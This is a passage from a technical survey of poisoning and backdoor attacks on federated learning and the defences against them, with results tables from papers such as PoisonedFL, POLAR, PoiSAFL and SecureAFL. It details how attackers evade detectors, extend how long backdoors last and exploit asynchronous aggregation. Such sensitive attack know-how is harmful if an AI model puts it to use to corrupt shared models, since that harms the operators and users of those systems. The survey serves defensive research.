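| FLAME | 37.5% / 37.0% / 80.1% | 12.3% / 12.0% / 28.1% |
| FLCert | 37.9% / 61.6% / 90.0% | 18.3% / 34.9% / 43.6% |
| FLDetector | 34.5% / 34.5% / 90.0% | 16.7% / 16.7% / 99.4% |

FLAME was the most effective defense, but it lowered accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points when there was no attack. FLCert lowered accuracy by nearly ten points on Purchase, and the attack still more than doubled the error.

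Other measurements support the explanation that the false updates add up. On Purchase with Multi-Krum, PoisonedFL moved the model about ten times as far from its starting point as any other attack. Multi-Krum kept only 32% of the false updates and FLAME 44%, but these were enough for the attack to work. A further test separated the effects of direction and size. Against the median, the trimmed mean and norm bounding, the attack worked about as well with enormous updates as with carefully sized ones. Careful sizing mattered against Multi-Krum and FLDetector, which discard whole updates or clients.

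Xie and colleagues varied the number of fake clients from 1% to 20% of the honest ones on CIFAR-10. At 5%, PoisonedFL already defeated every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME. They also varied the participation rate from 1% to 100% on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, and found that this had almost no effect.

The second result provides little evidence about absent attackers. At a participation rate of 1%, about 14 clients take part in each round. One client in six is fake, so the server still selects at least one fake client in about 92% of rounds. An attacker who took part once in 200 rounds would also have trouble with the calculation, because it uses the change between two consecutive models and the attacker would see only the combined change of 200 rounds.

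### The attack as a sequence of decisions

PoisonedFL fixes its plan in advance, but an attacker can instead learn when to be aggressive and when to hold back. *Learning to Attack Federated Learning* (Li, Sun and Zheng, 2022) describes the attacker's problem as a Markov decision process. In this process, a decision-maker observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high total reward.

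The state here consists of the current model and the set of compromised clients that the server has selected. The action is the false updates they send. A step of the process is not a round of training but a round with at least one compromised client. If $t(\tau)$ is the round in which the attacker appears for the $\tau$-th time, the reward is the rise in the model's loss $f$ between one appearance and the next, and the rewards over $H$ appearances add up to

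$$\sum_{\tau=0}^{H-1}\Big[f\big(w_{t(\tau+1)}\big)-f\big(w_{t(\tau)}\big)\Big]=f\big(w_{t(H)}\big)-f\big(w_{t(0)}\big)$$

Because the server selects clients at random, honest rounds can pass between the attacker's turns, and the plan counts these rounds as part of the transition from one state to the next. Suppose the loss is 0.5. An aggressive update raises it to 2.0, but honest training brings it back to 0.7 before the attacker's next turn, so the reward is 0.2. A milder update raises the loss only to 1.2, but the loss is still 1.0 at the attacker's next turn, so the reward is 0.5. An attacker who optimised a single round would choose the aggressive update because it raises the loss more at first.

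A real training run has far too few rounds for the attacker to learn by trial and error, so they practise on a simulator. They divide the difference between two models they have received by the number of rounds in between, then search for images that would have produced that change. The simulator uses these reconstructed images and the compromised clients' own data in place of the other clients' data. The attacker also has to know the server's aggregation rule, learning rate and selection rate, and the total number of clients.

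An update to a large network has too many entries to choose each one by trial and error, so Li, Sun and Zheng reduce the action to three numbers. These control how long the attacker searches for a harmful direction, how closely that direction must resemble an honest one, and how large the update is. They also limit the policy's input to the parameters of the last hidden layer and the number of compromised clients selected.

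In tests on handwritten digits, the attack began at round 100 of 1,000. When the server combined updates with Krum, accuracy quickly fell to about 10%. When it bounded the updates' norms and then took their median, accuracy fell to about 50% on average. In one run, the server happened to select five compromised clients around round 200, and accuracy dropped under every attack. It recovered quickly under the single-round attacks but stayed low under the learned policy.

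The learned attack still worked with 8 compromised clients out of 100 but did no significant damage with 7. When ten clients are selected per round, at least one compromised client takes part in 58% of rounds if there are 8 and 53% if there are 7, which is too small a difference to explain why the damage disappeared. Li, Sun and Zheng used the same random draws of clients throughout to make the comparison fair, so the threshold may depend partly on those draws. They also prove a limit on how much an inaccurate simulator can weaken the attack, but the proof assumes plain averaging and full participation, so it does not cover an attacker whose clients are selected only in some rounds.

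Preventing the reconstruction of images would help an operator only a little against this attack. Without reconstructed images, the attack still reduced accuracy to 20% or less, compared with less than 10% with them. Li, Sun and Zheng suggest changing the selection rate or the aggregation rule during training, which would make the simulator inaccurate, but they did not test this.

### Learned backdoors

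*Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method to backdoors. The state is the same, but the action now consists of settings for training a backdoored model, such as the share of poisoned examples, and for moving the model's most conspicuous entries closer to an honest update. The reward is higher when the shared model does well on both ordinary and backdoored inputs, and it accounts for any clean-up the server applies after training.

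In this version every round is a step, and the reward is zero in any round without a compromised client. The policy therefore gets no direct credit for a backdoor that survives those rounds, and benefits only if the backdoor is still there when a compromised client next takes part. Each reward is discounted by 1% for every round it lies in the future, so a reward 100 rounds away has 37% of its full weight.

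With 5 of 100 clients compromised and 10 selected per round, the learned attack's backdoor worked on almost all chosen inputs within 100 rounds against Krum and the median. Against norm bounding it took 220 rounds, while a standard backdoor attack never worked on more than 50% of the inputs. The learned attack also survived two methods for removing backdoors from a finished model, one that prunes some of its neurons and one that limits their output.

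This planning depends on the attacker knowing the server's defence. In one test, the attacker expected plain averaging but the server used norm bounding. The attack failed because the policy had learned to send large updates, which the server could easily neutralise. Keeping the aggregation rule secret is therefore an easy way to protect against this particular attack, but it prevents participants from checking how the server treats their updates. Li, Wu and colleagues also expect that an attacker could respond by preparing for the worst case and adjusting the policy during training.

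### Choosing which layers to alter

An attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only a few layers of the network. *POLAR* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to find the layers that matter most for the backdoor, so the rest of the update can stay unpoisoned.

In POLAR, a compromised client trains one clean and one backdoored model each round. POLAR assigns every layer a probability, uses these probabilities to draw combinations of layers, and copies those layers from the backdoored model into the clean one. The reward for a combination is the resulting model's backdoor success rate minus that of the fully backdoored model. A penalty on the number of layers keeps the change small. POLAR then shifts the probabilities towards combinations that did well, and the next round starts from the updated probabilities.

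POLAR learns over many rounds but does not plan ahead. The client tests each combination on its own copy of the model, before the server aggregates the clients' updates. The reward formula has no term for the server's response or for how long the backdoor will last, although Yu and colleagues describe the method as using feedback from aggregation.

The table compares POLAR with LP Attack, which chooses layers by a fixed rule, and BadNets, which alters the whole model. It gives average backdoor success over the last ten of 200 rounds. RLR is a defence in which the server reverses its step for parameters on which too few clients agree.

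| Model and defence | BadNets | LP Attack | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Multi-Krum | 3.6% | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| ResNet-18, FLAME | 7.6% | 93.0% | 92.7% |
| ResNet-18, RLR | 59.8% | 80.6% | 90.6% |
| VGG19, Multi-Krum | 7.3% | 41.5% | 83.4% |
| VGG19, RLR | 73.5% | 67.3% | 89.2% |
| Small network, RLR | 16.3% | 0.03% | 11.6% |

LP Attack does nearly as well on ResNet-18, so most of the benefit there comes from altering only some layers. Learning helps more on VGG19, which has a different structure. RLR largely stopped all three attacks on the small network, but accuracy there was 0.9 to 2.5 percentage points lower than with plain averaging under the same attacks. RLR gave little protection to the two larger networks.

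Yu and colleagues had a compromised client attack in every round by default, but also tested attacks in only every second, third, fourth or fifth round. Even at every fifth round, POLAR kept a comparable success rate on ResNet-18, while LP Attack lost almost all its effect against RLR. Regular intervals are easier for an attacker than random selection at the same average rate, because random selection can leave longer gaps. An attacker with a 20% chance of being selected in each round has an 11% chance of missing any given ten in a row, and a backdoor that can survive four honest rounds may not survive ten.

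In another test, the compromised clients came from a fixed pool of 2% to 10% of all clients, and POLAR again did best. If the server draws ten of 100 clients at random, it would select at least one client from a pool of two in only 19% of rounds. However, Yu and colleagues describe drawing a random part of the pool each round and do not state how often this left a round with no compromised clients.

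### How long a backdoor lasts

An attacker who expects to be selected only once can try to complete the attack in that round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2020 that a single compromised client can insert a backdoor this way if the server has no defence. In their method, called model replacement, the client trains a backdoored model locally, then enlarges its update so that averaging moves the shared model all the way to the backdoored one. With $n$ equally weighted clients, the update has to be about $n$ times the desired change. This works best late in training, when the honest updates are small and largely cancel out.

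Norm bounding is the obvious defence because the attacker's update has to be so large, and it did not reduce accuracy in the clean comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues. Even without a defence, the backdoor fades as later honest training changes the parameters that carry it.

Neurotoxin, published by Zhang and colleagues in 2022, addresses the fading. The attacker avoids the parameters that honest clients change most and places the backdoor in the others, where later updates are less likely to overwrite it. Anticipate, another attack from 2022, simulates the next few rounds of honest training when it constructs the malicious update. It assumes that the server uses plain averaging, and Li, Wu and colleagues report that it fails against Krum and the median.

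They also tested how long the effects of these attacks and their learned one lasted after the attackers stopped. The attackers were active for only the first 100 rounds, and the server used plain averaging. During those rounds, every method reached a success rate of nearly 100%. At round 300, after 200 rounds of honest training, the learned attack still had a success rate of 80%, while all the others were below 40%. Anticipate lasted longer than Neurotoxin but slowed the model's progress on ordinary inputs.

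Li, Wu and colleagues attribute the result to long-term planning. That is plausible but not certain, because the policy's training never included such a long absence. With 5 of 100 clients compromised, the wait between appearances in the simulator averages between two and three rounds. Another possible explanation is that the small changes that help the attack get past a defence are also hard to overwrite.

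A break of 200 rounds is realistic for a large system, since a model poisoner in the simulation by Shejwalkar and colleagues appears about once in 200 rounds. But such an attacker would have only one round to insert the backdoor, whereas the attackers in the test took part in about 42 of the first 100. The test also left out model replacement, the one method designed for a single appearance. It therefore shows how slowly an established backdoor fades, but not whether a rarely selected attacker could establish one.

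### A single attacker who has to wait for selection

*FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) assumes a much weaker attacker, who controls one client, sees only the models that the server sends out, and participates only when the server randomly selects that client. The attacker's updates must stay within a norm limit, and the false data must resemble real data.

The attack takes place during test-time adaptation, in which a trained model keeps adjusting to unlabelled data after deployment, for instance when a camera encounters fog. Clients share their adjustments through the server. The attacker uses altered images to adapt the model on their own client, to make the shared model worse for the other clients.

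To judge the effect of a poisoned batch in advance, the attacker needs to predict the next shared model. They average the changes between the last few models, subtract an estimate of their own contribution, and use the remainder to predict the other clients' next combined update. They then compare the predicted model with the real one and correct the method. This works only if the other clients' combined update changes slowly. The method also uses consecutive models, which a client that participates at random would often miss.

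The main experiments do not match the threat model. Five of the ten clients were malicious and poisoned half of the data in their batches, and Iftee and colleagues describe no random selection. The table shows the honest clients' accuracy for two adaptation methods, Tent and CoTTA, on images with artificial noise, blur and similar faults.

| Adaptation and sharing | CIFAR-10 images: clean / attacked | CIFAR-100 images: clean / attacked |
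|---|---|---|
| Tent, no sharing | 81.1% / 81.0% | 68.6% / 67.2% |
| Tent, federated averaging | 81.2% / 78.0% | 68.1% / 55.2% |
| CoTTA, no sharing | 81.8% / 78.5% | 66.2% / 61.7% |
| CoTTA, federated averaging | 81.6% / 74.8% | 65.9% / 50.7% |

The rows without sharing serve as a check, because poison cannot spread between clients that exchange nothing. Even there, accuracy with CoTTA fell by 3.3 and 4.5 points, perhaps because the honest half of the clients had harder images than the average of all ten. Whatever the cause, it probably also explains some of the loss with federated averaging. The 13-point loss with Tent on the CIFAR-100 images is the clearest evidence that the poison spreads.

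These rows also suggest that operators could defend against the attack by switching off sharing. Without an attack, clients that adapted on their own did about as well as those that shared, so switching it off would have done little harm to performance in these tests. Sharing might help more where each client sees very little data.

Iftee and colleagues also found that accuracy was lower when training had more rounds, which they attribute to the attacker having more opportunities. They increased the number of rounds from 75 to 1,500 by cutting the batch size from 200 images to 10. Small batches make test-time adaptation less reliable even without poison, so this test can't separate the effect of more opportunities from the effect of smaller batches.

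### Which results depend on constant attendance

The last column of the following table gives the share of rounds with at least one attacker. For the first six rows, this share follows from the number of compromised clients and the number of clients selected per round. The 2022 attack is the untargeted one by Li, Sun and Zheng, and the 2023 attack is the backdoor by Li, Wu and colleagues.

| Attack and test | Compromised clients | Clients per round | Rounds of training | Rounds with an attacker |
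|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedFL, standard | 240 of 1,440 | 144 | 6,000 or 10,000 | practically all |
| PoisonedFL, lowest participation | 240 of 1,440 | 14 | 6,000 | 92% |
| PoisonedFL, fewest attackers | 12 of 1,212 | 121 | 10,000 | 72% |
| 2022 attack, standard | 20 of 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 2022 attack, fewest attackers that succeeded | 8 of 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 58% |
| 2023 attack | 5 of 100 | 10 | 500 or 1,000 | 42% |
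| POLAR, standard | 10 of 100 | 10 | 200 | all |
| POLAR, longest interval | 10 of 100 | 10 | 200 | 20% |
| FedPoisonTTP | 5 of 10 | apparently 10 | 75 to 1,500 | all |

The standard results for POLAR and the main results for FedPoisonTTP depend on the attacker having a guaranteed place in every round. PoisonedFL has no such guarantee, but its standard test in effect provides one. The 2022 and 2023 attacks can handle random gaps in participation, though mostly gaps of a few rounds. In all of these tests, attackers participate far more often than they could expect to in the large system simulated by Shejwalkar and colleagues, where the expected rate is 4.9% of rounds for a data poisoner and 0.5% for a model poisoner.

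The results apply better to medium-sized federations in which the same few hundred clients return repeatedly. Xie and colleagues point out that in cross-silo systems, hospitals and banks usually go through some verification, which makes fake clients hard to add.

### Defences that remember each client

A server that can recognise returning clients can look for signs of a long-running attack in their past updates. FLDetector checks whether a client's updates are consistent with its earlier ones. In tests by Xie and colleagues, it completely removed the effect of MPAF and the Fang attack, but it classified all of PoisonedFL's fake clients as honest because their updates were so consistent. It also failed against POLAR, which kept an average success rate of 96% on ResNet-18. FLDetector can also add a lot of training. Xie and colleagues ran it for 300 rounds with every client taking part, then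 trained a new model from scratch.

The opposite check looks for clients that are too consistent. Many of the signs in an honest client's updates change between rounds, while those in PoisonedFL's updates never do. Xie and colleagues counted these changes and accurately identified the fake clients. When they altered the attack so that each fake client reversed a random 8% or so of its signs in every round, the detection rate fell to zero and the attack still worked. A second detector looked for groups of nearly identical updates over 20 rounds. It failed once the fake clients added enough random noise, even though the server knew the number of fake clients.

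They also tried limiting the total distance between the final model and the initial one, which needs no record of individual clients. This lowered the error, but the error remained high because the model had still moved in the attacker's direction.

*Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, presents AdaAggRL, a defence that reconstructs a few approximate training images from each client's update and compares those images instead of the updates. An honest client's images should resemble those from its earlier updates and those of the other clients, since its data stays much the same. A policy learned by reinforcement learning uses these similarities to set each client's weight, and clients that repeatedly look suspicious lose more and more weight.

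With 20 of 100 clients compromised, AdaAggRL outperformed five other defences against the 2022 attack. On handwritten digits spread unevenly among clients, the model reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 49% for the best of the other defences. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 75.3% and 64.5%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues did not test PoisonedFL. They suggest that future attackers could try to keep the reconstructed data stable, which would target the defence's main assumption.

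AdaAggRL increased the time per round by an average of 21% on the digits and 50% on CIFAR-10. The loss of privacy is probably the greater drawback. The server needs access to each client's separate update, which rules out secure aggregation, and it reconstructs the kind of data that federated learning is supposed to keep on the device.

All of these records require clients to take part more than once. In a federation of 100 clients with ten selected per round, each client takes part about 50 times in 500 rounds. A phone in a large cross-device system may take part only once, so the server has no earlier update from it to compare. An attacker who can create fake clients can also replace them after one round.

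## Do slow devices and late updates help or hinder an attacker?

Slow devices hinder an attacker who must rely on them, because their updates arrive late or not at all. But slow honest devices help an attacker whose compromised clients are fast, because those clients then supply a larger share of the updates. The honest updates also differ more from each other, which makes false ones harder to recognise.

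### Rounds with a deadline

In a synchronous round, all selected clients start from the same model, and the server waits for their updates, often only until a deadline. If the deadline is 60 seconds and a phone needs 20 seconds to train honestly and 5 to send its update, an attack that takes twice as much computation finishes after 45 seconds. An attack that takes three times as much finishes after 65 seconds, too late to have any effect.

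Attacks that use the honest clients' updates can also miss the end of the round. If the server selects 50 clients and closes the round after the first 40 updates, an attacker who waits for 40 honest updates is always too late. The attacker can instead estimate the honest updates from the compromised clients' own data, which is faster but less accurate.

These limits disappear if the attacker computes the false updates on a powerful machine, and the deadline may even help the attacker. If the server selects 100 clients, 10 of them compromised, and 30 honest phones miss the deadline, the attacker's share of the updates rises from 10% to 14.3% (10 of 70). A longer deadline would let the honest phones finish, but every round would take longer.

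### Why honest updates spread out

A server can let slow clients train less instead of dropping them, but this makes honest updates less alike. Suppose three clients each take ten training steps and send 0.28, 0.30 and 0.32. A false update of 0.60 would stand out. If the first client has time for only five steps and the third takes twenty, the three might send 0.14, 0.30 and 0.64, and 0.60 would look normal.

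The variance of the honest updates is about 160 times as large in the second case. Bareilles and colleagues' lower bound on the squared error an attacker can force is proportional to this variance, so the corresponding bound on the error itself grows about thirteenfold. The server could divide each update by the number of steps used to compute it, but a compromised client can lie about that number.

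Dropouts can instead hinder an attacker. If the slowest clients never report, the remaining updates may be more alike, which would make a false one easier to spot. However, the model then learns nothing from people with slow phones.

### Asynchronous and buffered training

In asynchronous training, the server doesn't wait for a group of clients. A client downloads the current model and trains on it, while the server keeps changing its own copy with updates from others. When the client's update arrives, the server applies it at once and sends the client the new model:

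$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\eta\,a(s_i)\,\Delta_i(w_{t-s_i})$$

Here $\eta$ is the server's step size, and $a(s_i)$ is a weight that usually falls as the staleness $s_i$ rises. If a client starts from version 100 and its update arrives when the server is at version 108, the staleness is 8.

Buffered training is a compromise between the two. In FedBuff, the best-known version, the server collects updates in a buffer of size $K$. When the buffer is full, the server combines the updates, changes the model and empties the buffer. *Unbounded Gradients in Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation* (2022) points out that $K=1$ gives plain asynchronous training. Some systems empty the buffer at regular intervals instead of waiting for it to fill.

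Servers commonly weight each update in inverse proportion to its staleness. If a buffer holds three updates with staleness 1, 2 and 4, their shares of the total weight are 57%, 29% and 14%. This protects the model from outdated information, but it also gives more influence to an attacker who reports quickly.

### Comparing updates that start from different models

When updates arrive singly, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum have nothing to compare. The median of one update is simply that update.

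A buffer lets the server compare updates with one another, but the server has to wait for the buffer to fill. For example, the clustering method in *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* (2024) needs updates from $2f+1$ clients to tolerate $f$ compromised ones, so it needs 21 to tolerate 10.

The updates in a buffer also start from different versions of the model. *AsyncFilter* (Kang and Li, 2024) plotted the updates of 500 clients learning to recognise handwritten digits. Updates with the same staleness clustered around a common centre, even when all clients had similar data. The differences between model versions were larger than those between honest and poisoned updates.

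This caused trouble for FLDetector, which judges clients by their past updates. Kang and Li tested it in buffered training with 20 of 100 clients compromised, using four attacks on each of four datasets. In 11 of the 16 cases, the model was less accurate with FLDetector than with no defence.

The paper's defence, AsyncFilter, compares each update only with others of the same staleness. It measures each update's distance from a running average for that staleness, sorts the distances into three clusters, and discards the updates in the most distant cluster. It improved accuracy in 12 of the 16 cases. On CINIC-10, an enlarged version of CIFAR-10, the model reached 53.2% accuracy with AsyncFilter under the Little Is Enough attack, compared with 26.3% without a defence and 10.3% with FLDetector.

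AsyncFilter always discards the most distant cluster of updates, even when every client is honest, so it tends to discard updates from clients with unusual data. Without an attack, it lowered accuracy on CINIC-10 from 56.0% to 53.4%, though it made little difference on the other datasets. Very stale updates are probably the hardest to judge, because few honest clients contribute to their running average. An attacker could exploit this by deliberately delaying an update, but Kang and Li did not test this.

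### Compromised clients that report more often

Without a schedule, each client's influence depends on how often it reports. Maric and Abbas give a formula for the attacker's share when compromised and honest clients take part at different rates. Suppose a fraction $q$ of $N$ clients is compromised, and each compromised client sends $r$ updates in the time an honest one sends one. The server then receives $rqN$ compromised and $(1-q)N$ honest updates, so the attacker's share is

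$$q_{\text{eff}}=\frac{rq}{rq+1-q}$$

If 5 of 100 clients are compromised and report three times as often as the others, the server receives 15 updates from them for every 95 from the others, so the attacker's share is 15/110, or 13.6%. The table also shows how often compromised clients would supply at least five of the ten updates in a buffer if updates arrived independently.

| Reporting rate of compromised clients | Share of updates | Buffers at least half compromised |
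|---|---|---|
| One third of the honest rate | 1.7% | below 0.0001% |
| Same as honest clients | 5.0% | 0.006% |
| 3 times | 13.6% | 0.65% |
| 10 times | 34.5% | 24% |
| 19 times | 50.0% | 62% |

Tripling the rate makes such a buffer about a hundred times as likely. Over 500 buffers, the chance of at least one such buffer rises from 3% to 96%. The attacker gains even more if the server gives stale updates less weight, because clients that report quickly usually send fresh updates.

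The simplest defence is to accept only one update per client in each buffer. Maric and Abbas suggest, but did not simulate, a more flexible cap that reduces a client's weight if the client takes part much more often than expected. Both measures waste some of the work of fast honest clients, and neither helps if the attacker can register more clients.

An attacker who compromises devices at random and does not change their speeds may do less damage when speeds are very unequal. In one experiment, Kang and Li made a few devices very fast and the rest much slower. With no defence, accuracy under three of four attacks was 3.5 to 18.6 percentage points higher than in their standard setting, perhaps because few of the compromised clients were fast. Kang and Li do not discuss this difference, and it may depend on which clients they happened to compromise.

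### An attack that uses staleness as cover

*PoiSAFL* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an untargeted attack on buffered training. The compromised clients report as quickly as the fastest honest ones, and their false models differ from the current model no more than an honest but outdated model might.

The attacker estimates the server's tolerance for stale updates from a compromised client's old model, which is as many rounds out of date as the stalest update in the system. The false model's distance from the current model can be at most 80% of the old model's, and its loss at most 2.5 times the old model's. Within these limits, which loosen as the server tolerates staler updates, the attacker trains the false model to misclassify as much as possible.

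Pang and colleagues tested the attack with 12 of 60 clients compromised. The table shows by how many percentage points it reduced accuracy, compared with the most harmful of six other attacks. AFLGuard compares each update with one that the server computes from clean data. Sageflow uses clean data to check each model's loss and the uncertainty of its predictions. FLARE compares the models' next-to-last layers.

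| Defence | FashionMNIST: best other attack | FashionMNIST: PoiSAFL | CIFAR-10: best other attack | CIFAR-10: PoiSAFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 8.2 | 65.8 | 14.8 | 56.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 22.2 | 22.3 | 18.1 | 31.5 |
| Norm bounding | 0.5 | 78.5 | 13.7 | 15.4 |
| FLARE | 19.9 | 29.4 | 46.5 | 21.6 |
| AFLGuard | 1.6 | 20.2 | 7.7 | 14.1 |
| Sageflow | 1.6 | 60.9 | 1.1 | 17.2 |

PoiSAFL is clearly dangerous, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the damage comes from the false models themselves. Its compromised clients reported more often than those in the other attacks, which kept their natural speeds. Honest clients' training times were spread evenly between one and six units of time, and the server combined updates after every unit. At these speeds, PoiSAFL's clients would supply about 39% of all updates, compared with about 22% in the other attacks. If the server weighted updates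 by the inverse of their staleness, PoiSAFL's share of the weight would be about 51%. A fairer test would have let compromised clients report equally often in every attack.

PoiSAFL did more damage as Pang and colleagues raised the maximum staleness from 3 to 9. They attribute this to greater differences among honest updates, but slower honest clients also send fewer updates, which could also explain the increase. If training times were again spread evenly up to each limit, the attacker's share of updates would rise from about 29% to 45%.

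They also argue that compromised slow clients are more dangerous in buffered than in fully asynchronous training, and two simple attacks did more harm in buffered training. However, the comparison used the same number of rounds for both, and an asynchronous round contains only one update. If the clients had the speeds of the main experiments, the 50 asynchronous rounds under attack lasted about two units of time, while the slowest clients need six to train once, so they had little chance to do harm.

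The attack also needs a lot of computing power. An honest client goes through its data once per update. On FashionMNIST, the attacker trains a first harmful model for 15 rounds and then each false model for up to 15 more. Pang and colleagues assume that all this training takes less time than the fastest honest client needs. If it took twice as long, the compromised clients would send updates half as often, and their share of the updates would fall from 39% to about 24%.

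Pang and colleagues suggest a possible defence in which the server uses only a random selection of the buffered updates at each level of staleness. This would limit how many fast compromised clients get into each round, but they expect it to reduce accuracy considerably when there is no attack. They did not test this defence.

### Defences that judge one update at a time

Four earlier defences handle updates that arrive one at a time. Kardam checks for abrupt changes in a client's updates. BASGD (*Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*, 2020) sorts updates into several buffers, averages each buffer, and takes the median of the averages. It is designed for attackers who don't know everything about the honest clients. Zeno++ and AFLGuard need clean data on the server, which they use to compute an update for comparison. Zeno++ accepts a client's update if it points in roughly the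 same direction as the server's, and then adjusts its length. AFLGuard requires both the direction and the length to be similar.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SecureAFL*, propose a defence that needs no clean data. The server first calculates how strongly a client's update has changed since its previous one, relative to how far the starting model has moved:

$$\lambda=\frac{\|\Delta_{\text{new}}-\Delta_{\text{last}}\|}{\|w_{\text{new}}-w_{\text{last}}\|}$$

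If the update changed by 0.6 while the model moved by 0.2, $\lambda$ is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. The server rejects the update if $\lambda$ is above the 80th percentile of all $\lambda$ values so far. It then uses the other clients' past updates to estimate what they would send now. Finally, it takes the median of these estimates and the new update, or of the estimates alone if it rejected the update.

The estimates provide the group of entries needed to take a median. They should also cancel the advantage of frequent reporting, since each client has at most one entry in the median no matter how many updates it sends. In tests on FashionMNIST, one type of backdoor worked on 7% of the chosen inputs with the full method and on 90% without the estimates.

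Gao and colleagues compared the methods with 50 clients, ten of them compromised, and updates up to ten versions old. The attackers knew the defence and saw all honest updates. The table gives results for CIFAR-10. In the Gaussian attack, compromised clients send random numbers. In Min-Max, they send a false update whose distance from any honest update is no more than the largest distance between two honest updates. Scaling is a backdoor attack that enlarges the update.

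| Defence | Error without attack | Error: Gaussian | Error: Min-Max | Error: adaptive attack | Backdoor success: Scaling | Backdoor success: Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 80% | 84% | 86% | 100% | 88% |
| Kardam | 25% | 45% | 82% | 87% | 42% | 71% |
| BASGD | 29% | 81% | 88% | 89% | 97% | 56% |
| Zeno++ | 23% | 33% | 34% | 32% | 54% | 37% |
| AFLGuard | 25% | 37% | 39% | 37% | 26% | 32% |
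| SecureAFL | 23% | 30% | 32% | 35% | 3% | 7% |

SecureAFL's advantage is largest against backdoors. Zeno++ is almost as good against untargeted attacks and slightly better against the adaptive attack. However, Zeno++ used 100 clean examples from the clients' own data, which a real server would not normally have. On FashionMNIST, SecureAFL remained stable when updates were up to 50 versions old, while Kardam and BASGD became much worse.

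These tests leave out the attacker's main advantages in asynchronous training. In each round, the simulation picks a client at random and gives it a randomly chosen old model, so no client is consistently slow and compromised clients report no more often than others. Gao and colleagues also did not test PoiSAFL, which they mistakenly list as a defence.

The harm to slow honest clients is therefore unknown, although the method gives some reasons for concern. If the typical values of $\lambda$ stay about the same, the server rejects roughly one update in five even without an attack. Between a slow client's rare reports, the method represents it only by an estimate based on old information. In a test on FashionMNIST, the average error of the estimates was 81% of the length of the true update early in training and still 59% near the end. Gao and colleagues interpret this as support for their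 proof, which requires only that the error have some upper limit, but estimates that meet this requirement can still be poor substitutes for the missing updates.

SecureAFL needs modest server time and memory for small federations. With 50 clients and a small network, it took 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.02 for undefended training, and used 0.456 gigabytes of memory. But the server stores three vectors for each client, and storing them for ResNet-18 and a million phones would require about 132 terabytes.

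Gao and colleagues suggest adding secure aggregation to SecureAFL for privacy, but SecureAFL's filter needs each client's individual update. Ordinary secure aggregation doesn't work with asynchronous training, and the version in *Secure Aggregation for Buffered Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2021) gives the server only the sum of a whole buffer of updates. An operator who wants this kind of privacy therefore can't use SecureAFL as described.

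### Attackers who block or delay other clients

An attacker can also interfere with the network to make honest clients late or absent. *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who blocks updates from selected clients so that the model fails on one class. The attacker can't read the encrypted updates but receives the shared model and sees who takes part in each round. The attacker can therefore look for clients that often take part when the model improves on the target class, since they probably hold examples of it.

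In a text-classification test, 15 of 60 clients held most of the target class. The attacker watched for 30 of 200 rounds and then blocked five clients. Accuracy on the class fell from 53% to 6%, while blocking five random clients had almost no effect. On handwritten digits, the same method lowered accuracy only from 80% to 78%, because the attacker identified fewer of the clients that held most of the target class. Overall accuracy barely changed, so an operator might not notice the attack.

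Blocking also strengthens poisoning. In another test on digits, with norm bounding and unencrypted messages, accuracy on the target class was 80% without an attack. It fell to 59% when the attacker blocked seven clients, to 66% when seven clients sent poisoned updates, and to 40% with both.

Severi and colleagues propose a defence in which the server identifies the most useful clients in the same way and selects them twice as often. In one text-classification test, blocking had reduced accuracy on the class from 87% to 17%, and the defence raised it to 96%. The defence requires the server to have examples of the class it wants to protect, and it means that the other clients are selected less often. A compromised client might send useful updates at first so that the server selects it more often later.

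The effect of delay depends on how the server handles late updates. In experiments in *FLINT* (2026), an attacker jammed one client's radio connection. Synchronous training stopped until the client could report, but the model was not damaged. Asynchronous training continued, but the client's stale updates raised the model's loss, and the harm could last after the jamming ended. A limit on staleness would exclude the oldest of these updates, but it would also exclude updates from honest clients that are always slow.

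Jamming does less harm when clients can still learn something useful on their own. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) reports a simulation of vehicles that exchange models directly. Average accuracy was 80% with all connections working and 68% with none, while the worst-performing vehicle's accuracy dropped from 70% to 47%.

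## What happens to an attack when updates are compressed?

Compression restricts what a malicious client can send, but it can also make honest updates differ so much that a false one is harder to recognise. Compression helps the defender most when the message format limits each client's influence, as a vote does.

### Three ways to shrink an update

Suppose a client has computed the update (0.90, −0.05, 0.30, −0.60, 0.10). At 32 bits per number, sending it takes 160 bits.

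*Top-k sparsification* keeps the *k* entries furthest from zero. With *k* = 2, the client sends 0.90 and −0.60 with their positions, and the server treats the other entries as zero. *Sign compression* sends only the sign of each entry. *Quantisation* rounds each entry to one of a few levels. A three-level version uses the largest absolute value, 0.90, as its scale and rounds every entry to 0.90, 0 or −0.90. It rounds at random so that the average result equals the original entry. For example, 0.30 becomes 0.90 a third of the time and 0 otherwise.

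The table gives the message sizes for ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, with top-k keeping 1% of the entries.

| Method | The example after compression | Size for ResNet-18 | What a malicious client can choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | unchanged | 44 MB | any value for every entry |
| Top-k | (0.90, 0, 0, −0.60, 0) | 0.8 MB | which *k* entries to send, and any values for them |
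| Signs | (+, −, +, −, +) | 1.4 MB | plus or minus for every entry |
| Three levels | for instance (0.90, 0, 0, −0.90, 0) | at most 2.8 MB | plus, minus or zero for every entry, and the scale |

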